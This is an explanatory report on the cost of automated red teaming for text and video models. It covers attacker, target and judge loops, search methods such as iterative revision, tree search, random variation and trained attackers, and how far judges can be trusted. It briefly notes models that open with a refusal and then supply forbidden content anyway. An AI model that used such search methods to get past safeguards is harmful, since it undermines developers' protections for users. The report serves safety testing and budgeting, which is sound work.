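# The cost of automated red teaming for video and real-time multimodal models

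## How automated red teaming works on text models

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In AI, red teamers usually try to make a model produce something its developer forbids, such as an insult or a stranger's phone number. People first did this by hand, writing one question after another. Automated red teaming uses software to write the test inputs, run them and score the outputs.

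Automated red teaming was developed on text chatbots. The same steps apply to video generators, which turn a written prompt into a clip, and to real-time multimodal models, which listen, watch and reply aloud, but each step costs more, takes longer and produces output that is harder to score. The text case is the baseline for judging how much testing a budget will cover on those newer systems.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, set out the basic design. The aim was to avoid the expense of paying people to write test questions, which limited the number and variety of tests. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Most later systems keep these three stages and also use the result of one test to shape the next.

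### The loop and its parts

A campaign starts from a policy, the developer's rules about what the model must not produce. Testers divide the policy into test goals, each specific enough for someone to decide whether an output meets it. An attacker model writes or revises the test inputs. The target is the model or complete product under test, including any filters on its inputs and outputs. The judge, which may be a model, a classifier or a person, decides whether an output violates the policy. An attempt is one test input sent to the target, together with the resulting output and its score.

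Software can now do most of the preparation too. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built at NVIDIA in which a tester states a goal in plain language. A large language model expands the description into concrete examples and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for deciding whether a reply meets the goal. The attacker model then writes a test input, the target replies, and a judge model scores the reply against the rubric. The attacker model receives the score as a reward.

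As a harmless example, suppose a supermarket runs a recipe assistant whose policy forbids it to recommend a brand. The goal of the test is to get a reply that names one. The attacker model receives this goal and writes a prompt asking which flour suits pizza dough. The assistant recommends strong white flour. The judge receives the rule, the question and the reply, and scores the reply 1 out of 5 because it names no brand. The attacker model then receives the reply and score, and writes a new prompt asking for a complete shopping list for a pizza evening. The assistant's list includes a well-known make of tinned tomatoes, so the judge returns a 5, and the software stores the whole record for a person to check. The search has used two attempts and six model calls.

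Campaigns usually report an attack success rate, which can be calculated per goal or per attempt. The supermarket test, with one success in two attempts at a single goal, scores 100% per goal or 50% per attempt. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the per-goal rate also counts a success after a single query the same as one that exhausts the budget. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) therefore gives the share of goals reached within five attempts, alongside the average number of attempts and the tokens spent. The success rate can change greatly with the number of attempts allowed. VentureBeat, a trade publication, listed rates for Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 model in coding environments of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred.

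### What each family of methods spends

The simplest method is to generate many prompts once and never revise them. Perez and colleagues had a language model generate half a million questions from a one-sentence instruction that took minutes to write. A classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive, so the method found many failures even though most questions produced none. If such a run finds no failures, the result applies only to the kind of question that the generator tends to write.

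Large numbers of prompts built from fixed templates find far fewer failures in recent models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran 7,826 test goals against Anthropic models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Applying six fixed transformations to each goal produced 46,956 attempts per model, with 80 confirmed failures on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Another one-shot method, in which an attacker model wrote one new prompt per goal, succeeded on 0.42% of goals against Fable 5 but 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The attacker model changed between those two rounds, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, planners should try one-shot methods, the cheapest family, before ruling them out.

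Iterative revision uses more queries per goal. A second model reads the target's last reply and rewrites the prompt, repeatedly, until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. Franco allowed 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams, or up to 96 attempts per goal. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43.8 target queries per case for a method of this type. It tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which also studied prompt injection, capped its search at ten rounds per case.

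Tree search revises several prompts in parallel and drops the weak ones. Franco's version made three revisions of each prompt, kept the best four prompts at each level and stopped at the third level. Starting from one prompt, it could produce at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 new prompts per goal. Yin and colleagues counted 48.3 queries per case for tree search in their set-up. Evolutionary search similarly produces variants of the prompts that scored well and selects among them.

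How long such a search should run depends on the target. In Franco's data, just over half of the tree-search successes came at the first level (247 of 477 against Fable 5, and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which uses an evolutionary method, most of the improvement against tougher targets came between the tenth and fiftieth attempts, while attacks on weaker models succeeded early. The two results are compatible because Franco's trees ended at the third level, so his data can't show what fifty attempts would have added.

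Repeated random variation needs no attacker model. The software makes small random changes to one prompt, sends every version and keeps the worst-scoring output. Generating the versions costs almost nothing, so the expense is in target replies and judging. Success tends to rise with the number of attempts in a fairly regular way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) describes runs of up to 10,000 trials for a single query.

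The last family trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding each success so that it writes better attacks over time. This requires many target queries up front. Yin and colleagues used 15,000 for training, then had the attacker write ten candidates per case. Tree search uses 48.3 queries per case, so the trained attacker needs fewer target queries in total once a campaign passes roughly 400 cases. This advantage holds only while the target stays the same. *Agent Against Agent* notes that such attackers often transfer poorly to other models, and puts the cost of 10,000 training queries at over $100 for a model such as GPT-5.

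Trained attackers also tend to repeat themselves. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that drew offensive replies with more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added a reward for variety to address this problem. Yin and colleagues saw the same repetition against strong defences and adjusted the training to keep the attacker exploring when successes were rare.

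OpenAI has taken this approach furthest. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a varied population of targets, because early runs against one target had settled on a narrow class of attacks. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives success rates of 84% for the attacker and 13% for human red teamers on a set of prompt-injection scenarios held out of training. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the model misses. For GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI ran new rounds with its latest attackers and also replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which takes less effort than finding new ones.

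### How judges score text

For some goals, a few lines of code can check whether an attack succeeded, for example by searching the reply for a social security number or for a PIN that the model was instructed to keep secret. When the policy depends on what a reply means, testers use either a trained classifier or a language-model judge. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It costs little to run but can apply only the policy used to label those examples. A language-model judge is a general model that receives the rubric, the test input and the reply, so testers can apply a new policy just by changing the rubric. It can also grade replies on a scale. Wallace and colleagues scored some outputs by how close they were to a maximally harmful answer, so the attacker model can use the scores to improve even when every attempt fails.

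Both kinds make mistakes that a human reader would be unlikely to make. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming*, the attacker model asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. The target replied politely that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier gave the reply a 0.987 probability of being toxic.

Researchers measure such errors by comparing judges' labels with people's. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that people also call harmful, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) used 596 outputs, each labeled by three people. A trained classifier reached a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three small language models acting as judges had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, which means the weakest missed about 94% of the harmful outputs.

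Larger models are better judges. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one human annotator on 185 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for harmful compliance. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language-model judges agreed with three people about as often as the people agreed with one another, with exact agreement near 0.85 on final responses, though the sample was only 80. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, found lower agreement, with a kappa of 0.64 on 3,000 outputs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges fairly good at spotting explicit harm such as violence but generally poor at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance.

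In contrast to these mostly reassuring figures, Schwinn and colleagues found that the accuracy of four established safety judges was often close to chance. They collected 6,642 human labels on outputs from real attacks, all of which a first automated judge had already called harmful. Of these labels, 1,437 were "harmful" and 5,205 were "harmless". They then tested the four judges on a balanced selection from this set. The sample is deliberately hard, and those judges are smaller and older than the best models of late 2026. But the sample suits red teaming, because a search collects exactly the outputs that a judge flags. With 10,000 random variations of one prompt, even a judge that only occasionally raises a false alarm will almost certainly count a harmless output as a success.

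A judge's errors bias the reported rate when they fall mostly in one direction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge marked as compliant 212 responses that people had labelled refusals, and made the opposite mistake 10 times. Average vulnerability was 0.477 by the judge's verdicts and 0.301 by the human labels.

Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This is sound if the precision is measured on the campaign's own outputs, because precision falls as real failures become rarer. Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the 596 outputs were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If the same classifier judged 10,000 attempts, of which 300 truly broke the policy, it would catch about 292 of the 300 and wrongly flag about 1,550 of the rest. Its precision would drop from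 0.835 to about 0.16.

Franco judged outputs in two stages. A fast scorer steered the search and flagged outputs, which a panel of five frontier models from five vendors then re-examined. An output counted as a failure only if four of the five agreed. The share of flagged outputs that the panel confirmed ranged from 15.5% to 93.8% across campaigns. Even these current models differed widely in strictness. The strictest confirmed 20.0% of the flagged outputs as harmful, and the most permissive confirmed 66.5%.

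The panel had to review only 6,840 outputs from a campaign of hundreds of thousands of attempts, but this arrangement cannot catch failures that the first scorer missed.

People still make the final check on automated scores. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found eight practitioners who added some human inspection to their automated scoring. Some hired online workers and others asked students or colleagues, with no shared standard for choosing annotators.

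### The price of 10,000 attempts

All of these costs fit into one formula:

**total cost = N × (attack + generation + judging) + outputs reviewed by people × cost of a review**

N is the number of attempts, including failed ones and any used to train an attacker. "Attack" is the cost of writing one test input, "generation" is the cost of producing the target's output, and "judging" is the cost of scoring that output.

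Developers charge for text models by the token, a unit somewhat shorter than a word, with separate prices for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. In this example, the attacker model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300, the target reads those 300 and writes 500, and the judge reads 1,200 and writes 100. The table uses the rates on Anthropic's *Pricing* page and, for one target, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's cheapest current model, Sonnet 5.5 is a mid-range model, and Fable 5.2 is its most capable model on general release.

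| Attacker and judge | Target | Attack | Generation | Judging | Total for 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | $2.50 | $2.80 | $1.70 | $7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | $50 | $56 | $34 | $140 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | $50 | $224 | $34 | $308 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $280 | $34 | $364 |

An attempt on a leading model therefore costs three to four cents. *AMT-X* (2026) measured a comparable cost of $0.067 per attack, with $0.020 going to the attacker model and $0.046 to the targets. Its attacks were conversations, with a median of two turns to success, and the estimate lists no cost for judging.

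If the target writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, billed as output, the total in the Fable 5.2 row rises by $800. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait to be processed in a batch, which suits one-shot generation but not a search that needs each reply before it can write the next prompt. Commercial models may also refuse to write attacks, so Franco ran an open-weight attacker model without safety training on local hardware. This replaces token charges with the cost of the machines.

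Human review can be the largest expense. If a reviewer is paid $30 an hour and spends one minute on each output, each review costs $0.50. Checking the roughly 1,840 outputs that Gao's classifier would flag in the earlier example would then cost $920, three times the machine bill for testing Fable 5.2. Reviewing a random sample of 200 flagged outputs would cost $100 and is enough for a rough estimate of the classifier's precision.

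The total can be high even when the price per attempt is low. Franco's iterative method allows up to 96 attempts on each of 7,826 goals, or about 751,000 attempts, which would cost about $23,000 at 3.1 cents each. Stopping at the first success lowers the total, but for most goals no attempt succeeds. Franco abandoned the iterative campaign against Fable 5.1 because of the cost after the credits ran out.

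### Why the loop works on text

Testers can afford to waste attempts on text models because each one costs so little. Perez and colleagues could therefore discard more than 480,000 questions. Random variation would be pointless if a tester could pay for only twenty attempts. The low cost also lets a campaign cover thousands of goals and still retry the ones that look promising.

The search also depends on quick feedback. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker model a fixed number of calls to a target and compared independent tries with a sequence in which the attacker saw each result before writing the next prompt. The sequence reached more goals, and its lead grew as the number of calls rose. But attempts in a sequence must run one after another, so the time per attempt limits how many a search can make in a day. *AutoPI* (2026), a prompt-injection system for text agents, produced about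 100 attempts a minute on two GPUs, the specialised chips that run these models. The more elaborate method from *Agent Against Agent* produced about two a minute on the same hardware. At those speeds, 10,000 attempts would take about an hour and forty minutes with *AutoPI* and about three and a half days with the other method.

Finally, a judge can read an entire text output. A 500-token reply fits easily into a single call with the question and the rubric, and a person can read it in a minute or two. When Franco read a random selection of outputs that the panel had unanimously called harmful, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then supplied the forbidden content anyway. A judge that saw only the opening lines would have called those outputs harmless. Judges of video often see only a handful of still frames, so they risk missing harmful content in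 the same way on every clip.

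## What one video attempt costs

Producing the output accounts for nearly all the cost of testing a video model, whereas with a text model, writing the test input, producing the reply and scoring it cost roughly similar amounts. *CollabVR* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model (one that reads images or video together with text and answers in text) plans a clip and then checks it. An average task cost $3.21 for 21.4 seconds of video from Google's Veo 3.1 Fast and a total of $0.026 for six or seven calls to the vision-language model.

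### How a diffusion model makes a clip

Many current video generators are latent diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small stages until a picture remains. A latent one does this on a compressed version of the video, which is much smaller than the full set of pixels. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) analysed the computation inside Wan2.1, an open model from Alibaba that was then the most downloaded text-to-video model on the sharing site Hugging Face.

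Wan2.1 first uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. It then fills a compressed grid with noise generated from a random starting number, the seed, so the same prompt with another seed gives a different video. Next, a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies chatbots, processes the noisy grid and the encoded prompt and predicts what to remove. Wan2.1 runs this denoising step 50 times by default. Finally, a decoder expands the cleaned grid into full-size frames.

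Each denoising step needs two passes through the transformer, one with the prompt and one without it. The software uses the difference between the two predictions to push the video further towards the prompt, a technique called classifier-free guidance. A default clip has 50 steps and so takes 100 passes, while the encoder runs only at the start and the decoder only at the end. A tester who retries a promising prompt with a new seed can reuse the encoded prompt but must run all 100 passes again, so a retry takes about as much compute as a new prompt.

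The video model Wan2.1 works on all of a clip's frames at once, so a tester has to pay for every step of the computation before there is a finished clip to judge. A chatbot's reply appears word by word, so a tester can stop it as soon as the chatbot refuses.

### Why longer and sharper clips cost so much more

The transformer divides the compressed video into tokens, much as a language model divides text. In Wan2.1 one token covers a block 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and four frames deep. For T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, Delavande and colleagues give the count as:

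**tokens = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)**

The default clip has 81 frames at 720 × 1280 pixels and lasts a little over five seconds:

(1 + 81/4) × (720/16) × (1280/16) = 21.25 × 45 × 80 = 76,500 tokens

The formula slightly overestimates the token count, but the error of about 1% is too small to matter in a budget. For 77 frames at 768 × 1280, it gives 77,760 tokens. Wu, Min and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the same model for speed in *JetDiffusion*, counted 76,800.

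The transformer keeps a moving object consistent across frames by using attention, which compares every token with every other token. With 76,500 tokens, each layer compares about 5.9 billion pairs. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the rest of the layer's computation, which handles each token separately.

Delavande and colleagues counted the operations in the smaller version of Wan2.1, which has 1.3 billion parameters. For ℓ tokens, each represented by d numbers (2,048 in this model), each layer uses 4ℓ²d operations to compare the tokens with one another and about 28ℓd² for everything else. At 76,500 tokens, the comparisons make up about 84% of the total. The two are equal at roughly 14,000 tokens, so for very small clips the total grows more slowly than the square of the token count.

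Generating one clip takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations across 32 layers, two passes per step and 50 steps. An H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second, and Delavande and colleagues estimate that Wan2.1 sustains 45.6% of that. At that rate the clip should take about 406 seconds, close to the 410 seconds they measured.

They had fitted the 45.6% to their own timings, so some agreement is expected. Using one fixed percentage for very different clips is a better test. The predicted times were off by an average of 1.9% when they varied the number of denoising steps from 1 to 200, 10.5% when they varied the number of frames, and 14.0% when they varied the resolution.

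By these formulas, doubling the length of a default clip multiplies its cost by about 3.5. Halving both height and width divides the cost by about 11, and halving the number of denoising steps halves it. Either saving can also degrade the picture, which may change what a judge sees in it.

### Measured times and rental costs

Delavande and colleagues timed seven open models on an H100 at their default settings. The table shows six of them, with total energy for the GPU, processor and memory. The last two columns scale the figures to 10,000 clips. The rental cost uses 2026 rates for H100-class hardware from *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026). These rates range from $0.0006 to $0.0022 per GPU-second, or about $2.20 to $7.90 an hour.

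| Model | Time per clip | Energy per clip | GPU-hours for 10,000 clips | Rental for 10,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B | 1,875 s | 415 Wh | 5,208 | $11,250–$41,250 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 410 s | 91 Wh | 1,139 | $2,460–$9,020 |
| Mochi 1 | 263 s | 52 Wh | 731 | $1,580–$5,790 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 124 s | 25 Wh | 344 | $740–$2,730 |
| LTX-Video | 9.7 s | 3.7 Wh | 27 | $58–$213 |
| AnimateDiff | 0.68 s | 0.14 Wh | 1.9 | $4–$15 |

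A single GPU would need 217 days to make 10,000 clips with Wan2.1-14B. A hundred GPUs would finish in just over two days, at the same total cost. With LTX-Video, one GPU could make the same number of clips in 27 hours.

The settings account for much of the spread. AnimateDiff made 16 frames of 512 × 512 pixels in four steps, while Wan2.1 made 81 frames at 720 × 1280 in 50 steps. Parameter count is a poor guide to speed. *LTX-2* (2026) reports 1.22 seconds per denoising step on an H100 for a 19-billion-parameter model that generates both sound and video. Wan 2.2-14B, which is smaller and doesn't generate sound, took 22.30 seconds per step.

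*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with measurements on newer B200 GPUs, using the most energy-efficient configuration for each model. One video took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules of GPU energy, or about 7 to 322 Wh. HunyuanVideo used the most, generating 129 frames at 720p. It used four times as much energy as Wan2.1-14B, which ran at a lower resolution than in the Delavande tests. CogVideoX 1.5 has only 5 billion parameters but also used more than Wan2.1-14B because it produced larger frames.

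Chung and colleagues measured an average of 184 joules for a chat reply and 4,625 joules for an answer that involved long reasoning. The least energy-intensive video in their tests used about as much energy as 140 chat replies or six long-reasoning answers, and the most energy-intensive used as much energy as 250 long-reasoning answers.

Part of the gap exists because sharing a GPU between customers reduces energy use more for chat than for video. A GPU that answers one chat request at a time is partly idle, and Chung and colleagues found that handling many requests together can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. A single video already keeps the GPU busy. Coignion and colleagues cite measurements in which the energy per video varied by only 3.3% as the batch grew from one clip to four. Testers can therefore expect to save little by sending video requests in bulk, unless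 the provider offers a discount for some other reason.

Electricity is a small part of the bill. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 415 Wh used to generate a Wan2.1-14B clip costs about 4 cents, while renting the GPU for 1,875 seconds costs $1.10 to $4.10.

### What providers charge

Anyone testing a closed model has to pay the provider's price for each clip. *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) lists prices for 30 video services, ranging from $0.010 to $0.2419 per second of 720p video without sound. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) quotes two newer prices from a public leaderboard, which in autumn 2026 listed Google's Omni 1.1 at $9.64 per minute of video and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 at $40.82. The next table uses some of these prices to calculate the cost of eight-second clips.

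| Service | Price per second | One 8-second clip | 10,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat Video Distilled | $0.010 | $0.08 | $800 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.030 | $0.24 | $2,400 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | $0.080 | $0.64 | $6,400 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | $0.140 | $1.12 | $11,200 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.200 | $1.60 | $16,000 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | $0.242 | $1.94 | $19,400 |
| Seedance 2.5 | $0.680 | $5.44 | $54,400 |

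These totals cover generation only. Adding $50 for an attacker model, as in the text example, would barely change any of them. The full text campaign against Fable 5.2 cost $308. The same number of attempts costs at least 2.6 times as much on the cheapest video service here, about 50 times as much on Veo 3.1 and nearly 180 times on Seedance 2.5.

The price also depends on the seller. The experiments in *Video models are in-context learners* used Seedance 2.5 through Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, at $58.06 per minute. At that rate, 10,000 clips would cost about $77,400, or $23,000 more than at the leaderboard's price.

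Buying clips from a hosted model can also be cheaper than generating them on rented GPUs. A 5.4-second clip from the hosted Wan 2.2 A14B costs about 43 cents. Generating a clip of the same length with the earlier Wan2.1-14B and its default code costs at least $1.10 in GPU rental, because that code lacks the shortcuts that commercial services use. But a hosted copy may behave differently from a self-run one, since the host can add its own filters.

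The largest text campaigns would be impractical at these prices. The 751,000 attempts of Franco's full iterative method, priced earlier at about $23,000 on a leading text model, would cost $1.2 million as Veo 3.1 clips. Cost also limits ordinary evaluations, which need far fewer clips. *VGI-Bench* (2026), a test of visual reasoning in models such as Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and Kling 3.0, ran only half of its instances for each task because of the cost.

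### What faster generators change

The 2025 measurements are of models running with little optimisation. Since then, researchers have cut the cost of running some models so much that a video attempt can cost as little as a text attempt.

Wu and colleagues give the clearest account of where the savings come from. They started with Wan2.1-14B at 720p on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, where one clip would take 3,177 seconds. Their changes had these effects, in order:

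| Change | Time per clip |
|---|---|
| Original: 50 steps, two passes per step | 3,177 s |
| One pass per step | 1,591 s |
| Three steps | 100 s |
| Each token compared with only a tenth of the others, at lower numerical precision | 34.7 s |
| Lower precision in the rest of the transformer | 15.6 s |
| Smaller decoder | 11.6 s |

Cutting the number of passes from 100 to three makes generation about 32 times faster. This relies on distillation, in which developers train a copy of the model to produce in a few steps what the original produces in many. The remaining changes make it about nine times faster again. The decoder and other work outside the transformer took less than 0.2% of the original time, but once the transformer was fast, replacing the decoder cut the remaining time by a quarter. Wu and colleagues estimated the times for most of the slower configurations because the original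 model doesn't fit in the card's memory, but they timed the final version directly.

On a GB300, a current data-centre GPU, the same method cut the time to generate a clip from 489 seconds to 4.1 seconds. The faster model scored at least as well as the original on VBench, a standard test of video quality.

Generating 10,000 clips at 11.6 seconds each takes about 32 GPU-hours. Even at the highest H100 rate, which probably overstates the price of a consumer card, that costs $256, less than the text campaign against Fable 5.2. Other open models are also cheap. In *VidRouteBench*, Wang (2026) measured costs of $0.0025 to $0.298 per clip across 16 combinations of model and settings.

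Some generators now produce video fast enough for a user to steer it while watching. *FastFrames* (2026) reports a latency of 36 milliseconds at 480p for a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one B200 GPU. A 14-billion-parameter version takes 45 milliseconds but needs eight B200s. If the larger version generates video in real time, a ten-second attempt uses 80 GPU-seconds, less than a twentieth of the GPU time Wan2.1-14B needed for five seconds of video.

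Testing a faster, compressed copy of a model is cheap, but the result applies directly only if that copy is the one the company releases. Wu and colleagues warn that compression may alter a model's behaviour, including its safety mechanisms. A prompt that fails on the three-step version might succeed on the 50-step original, or the other way round.

Closed services have already made some of these savings. Coignion and colleagues found that Seedance 1.5 used about 28% of the energy that the default Wan2.1 code would need for the same clip, and Veo 3 about 8%. An eight-second clip from Seedance 1.5 at 720p still took about 525 seconds on an H100, or $0.30 to $1.20 in rental. Coignion and colleagues estimate that the provider's idle machines, cooling, storage and training raise the average energy for a commercial video from 24.4 Wh on the GPU to about 100 Wh in total.

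Prices for existing models have nevertheless fallen. Veo 3.1 cost $0.40 per second, with or without sound, in the paper *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (July 2026), and $0.20 in the October list. But new high-end models cost more. Seedance 2.5, for example, costs nearly three times as much per second as Seedance 2.0 Fast.

Efficiency gains may not lower the energy used per video in the long run, because providers can use them to offer longer and sharper clips. Most of the Sora videos that Coignion and colleagues collected in early 2026 were five seconds long at 480p. In their reference scenario, resolution and length keep growing, and GPU energy per video rises almost ninefold by 2030 despite better hardware and software. If resolution and length stay the same, it falls by more than half. Both outcomes depend on assumed growth rates, but they show how quickly the quadratic growth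 of attention compute can offset an efficiency gain.

As of late 2026, video attempts are still expensive on the leading closed models, such as Seedance 2.5 and the full version of Veo 3.1, and on large open models run with default code. They are moderately priced on the "lite" versions of closed models and cheap on distilled open models.

Text attempts can also be expensive. The figure of three to four cents per attempt assumed a single short exchange. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, rereads its growing record at each step. Suppose an agent built on Fable 5.2 makes 20 calls in one attempt, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 each time. At the rates behind the earlier table ($8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written), the attempt costs $3.60 before any discount for repeated text. That is more than twice the price of an eight-second clip from Veo 3.1.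 A budget should therefore be based on what one attempt involves, because the label "text" or "video" is only a rough guide to the cost.

### Rate limits

Money is often not the only constraint. Providers cap how many requests a customer can send per minute or run at the same time. With a slow generator, the cap on simultaneous requests decides how long a campaign takes:

**clips per hour = simultaneous requests × 3,600 / seconds per clip**

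*From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) reports that generating a video typically took more than 60 seconds in its tests, while rewriting a prompt took three to five seconds. If a provider allows five requests at once and each takes a minute, a tester gets 300 clips an hour. At that rate, 10,000 clips take about 33 hours, and the 751,000 attempts of Franco's full method would take 104 days.

A search that revises its prompts one after another is even slower. Rewriting and generation take 64 seconds, so one chain of attempts can make at most 1,350 rounds a day, and scoring reduces that further. Running many chains in parallel uses the full allowance but doesn't speed up any single chain. On Wan2.1-14B with its default code, ten rounds of revision take more than five hours, even if the tester rents more GPUs to generate separate clips.

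Rate limits also affect the choice between a cheap service and an expensive one. If a service costs half as much but allows a fifth as many simultaneous requests, a team with a fixed release date may complete fewer attempts with it. Tam and colleagues list only prices, so a planner has to get the limits from each provider, ideally before choosing the number of attempts.

### Paying for clips that a filter blocks

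A commercial video service may check the prompt, the finished clip or both. Rejecting the prompt avoids the expensive step of generating the video, but if the service rejects the finished clip, that step is already complete and the tester receives only a block notice.

Red teaming runs into this more than ordinary use, since its prompts aim at forbidden content. Take 10,000 attempts on Veo 3.1 at $1.60 per clip, and suppose that the service rejects 40% of the prompts at once. It then generates 6,000 clips. If a second filter withholds a quarter of those, the tester sees 4,500. If the provider bills for every clip it generates, the campaign costs $9,600, of which $2,400 pays for videos that the tester never sees. When the provider charges for withheld clips, the cost of each visible one is:

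**cost per visible clip = price per clip / (1 − share withheld after generation)**

If the provider charges for withheld clips, each visible clip costs $2.13 when a quarter are withheld and $8.00 when 80% are. Providers set their own rules on whether blocked clips are free, and those rules can affect the cost more than the difference in price between two services. A trial of perhaps a hundred attempts would reveal both the billing rule and the share of clips blocked. A tester who runs an open model pays the same for GPU time whether or not a filter then blocks the clip.

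A blocked clip still counts as a failed attempt because the filters are part of the target. But it gives the attacker model little to learn from, since the block notice may be the same for a near miss, a clear violation and a false alarm.

Developers testing their own products can avoid most of this waste by saving each clip before the output filter acts on it, then scoring the clip and recording the filter's decision separately. Each paid attempt then tests both the generator and the filter. Outside testers usually get only the final result, so they have to pay for more attempts to learn the same amount.

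## How many attempts a search needs

The number of clips a campaign needs depends on what the tester wants to learn. A handful may be enough to find one failure, but showing that failures are rare takes far more, because only a long run of clips without a failure can rule out a low failure rate.

### Finding a failure and bounding the failure rate

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of breaking the policy, independently of the others. The first failure then takes 1/p attempts on average: eight if one clip in eight breaks the policy, 1,000 if one in a thousand does. Luck matters a great deal, though. When p is small, a tester who has made 1/p attempts still has a 37% chance of having found nothing. The chance of at least one failure in N attempts is:

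**1 − (1 − p)^N**

It reaches 95% at roughly N = 3/p.

A tester who finds nothing can use the same formula to put a ceiling on p. The chance of N clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^N. The ceiling is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N

After N independent attempts without a failure, the failure rate p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The approximation relies on ln(1 − p) being very close to −p when p is small.

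The table below gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at a given rate. The same number of attempts without a failure is needed to show that the rate is lower. The costs are for Wan2.1-14B with its default code, at 1,875 seconds per clip, and for eight-second clips from Veo 3.1, at $1.60 each.

| Failure rate | Average attempts to the first failure | Attempts for a 95% chance of a failure, or clean attempts for a 95% bound | GPU-hours, Wan2.1-14B | Cost, Veo 3.1 |
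|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 15 | $46 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 156 | $478 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,560 | $4,792 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 15,602 | $47,930 |

Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clips with no failures. The same number of attempts on a leading text model costs about $100. This bound is still loose for a popular service, because a 0.1% failure rate means 1,000 failures per million clips.

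One failure in N clips raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so a tester who sees one needs roughly 4,700 clips in total to support a bound of 0.1%. If the developer then changes the model to fix that failure, the tester has to start the count again, because the earlier clips were run on a different model.

If the judge misses some real failures, the bound also rises, to 3/(N × recall), where recall is the share of real failures the judge catches. The best recall among the small language models that Gao tested as judges was 0.65. At that recall, 3,000 clips with no detected failures would support a bound of 0.15%, and a bound of 0.1% would take about 4,600 such clips.

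The assumption most likely to fail is that the attempts are independent. A tester might make 3,000 clips by running 300 prompts ten times each. If every prompt either always failed or never failed, the nine repeats of each would add no information, and the bound would be 3/300, or 1%, rather than 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Repeats usually add some information, but less than new prompts would, so running many prompts once gives a better bound than running a few prompts many times.

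The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. A search chooses each new prompt based on earlier results, so its attempts are not independent samples of users' prompts. A failed search of 3,000 clips is good evidence that this kind of attacker would struggle, but estimating the failure rate in ordinary use requires a separate random sample of realistic prompts.

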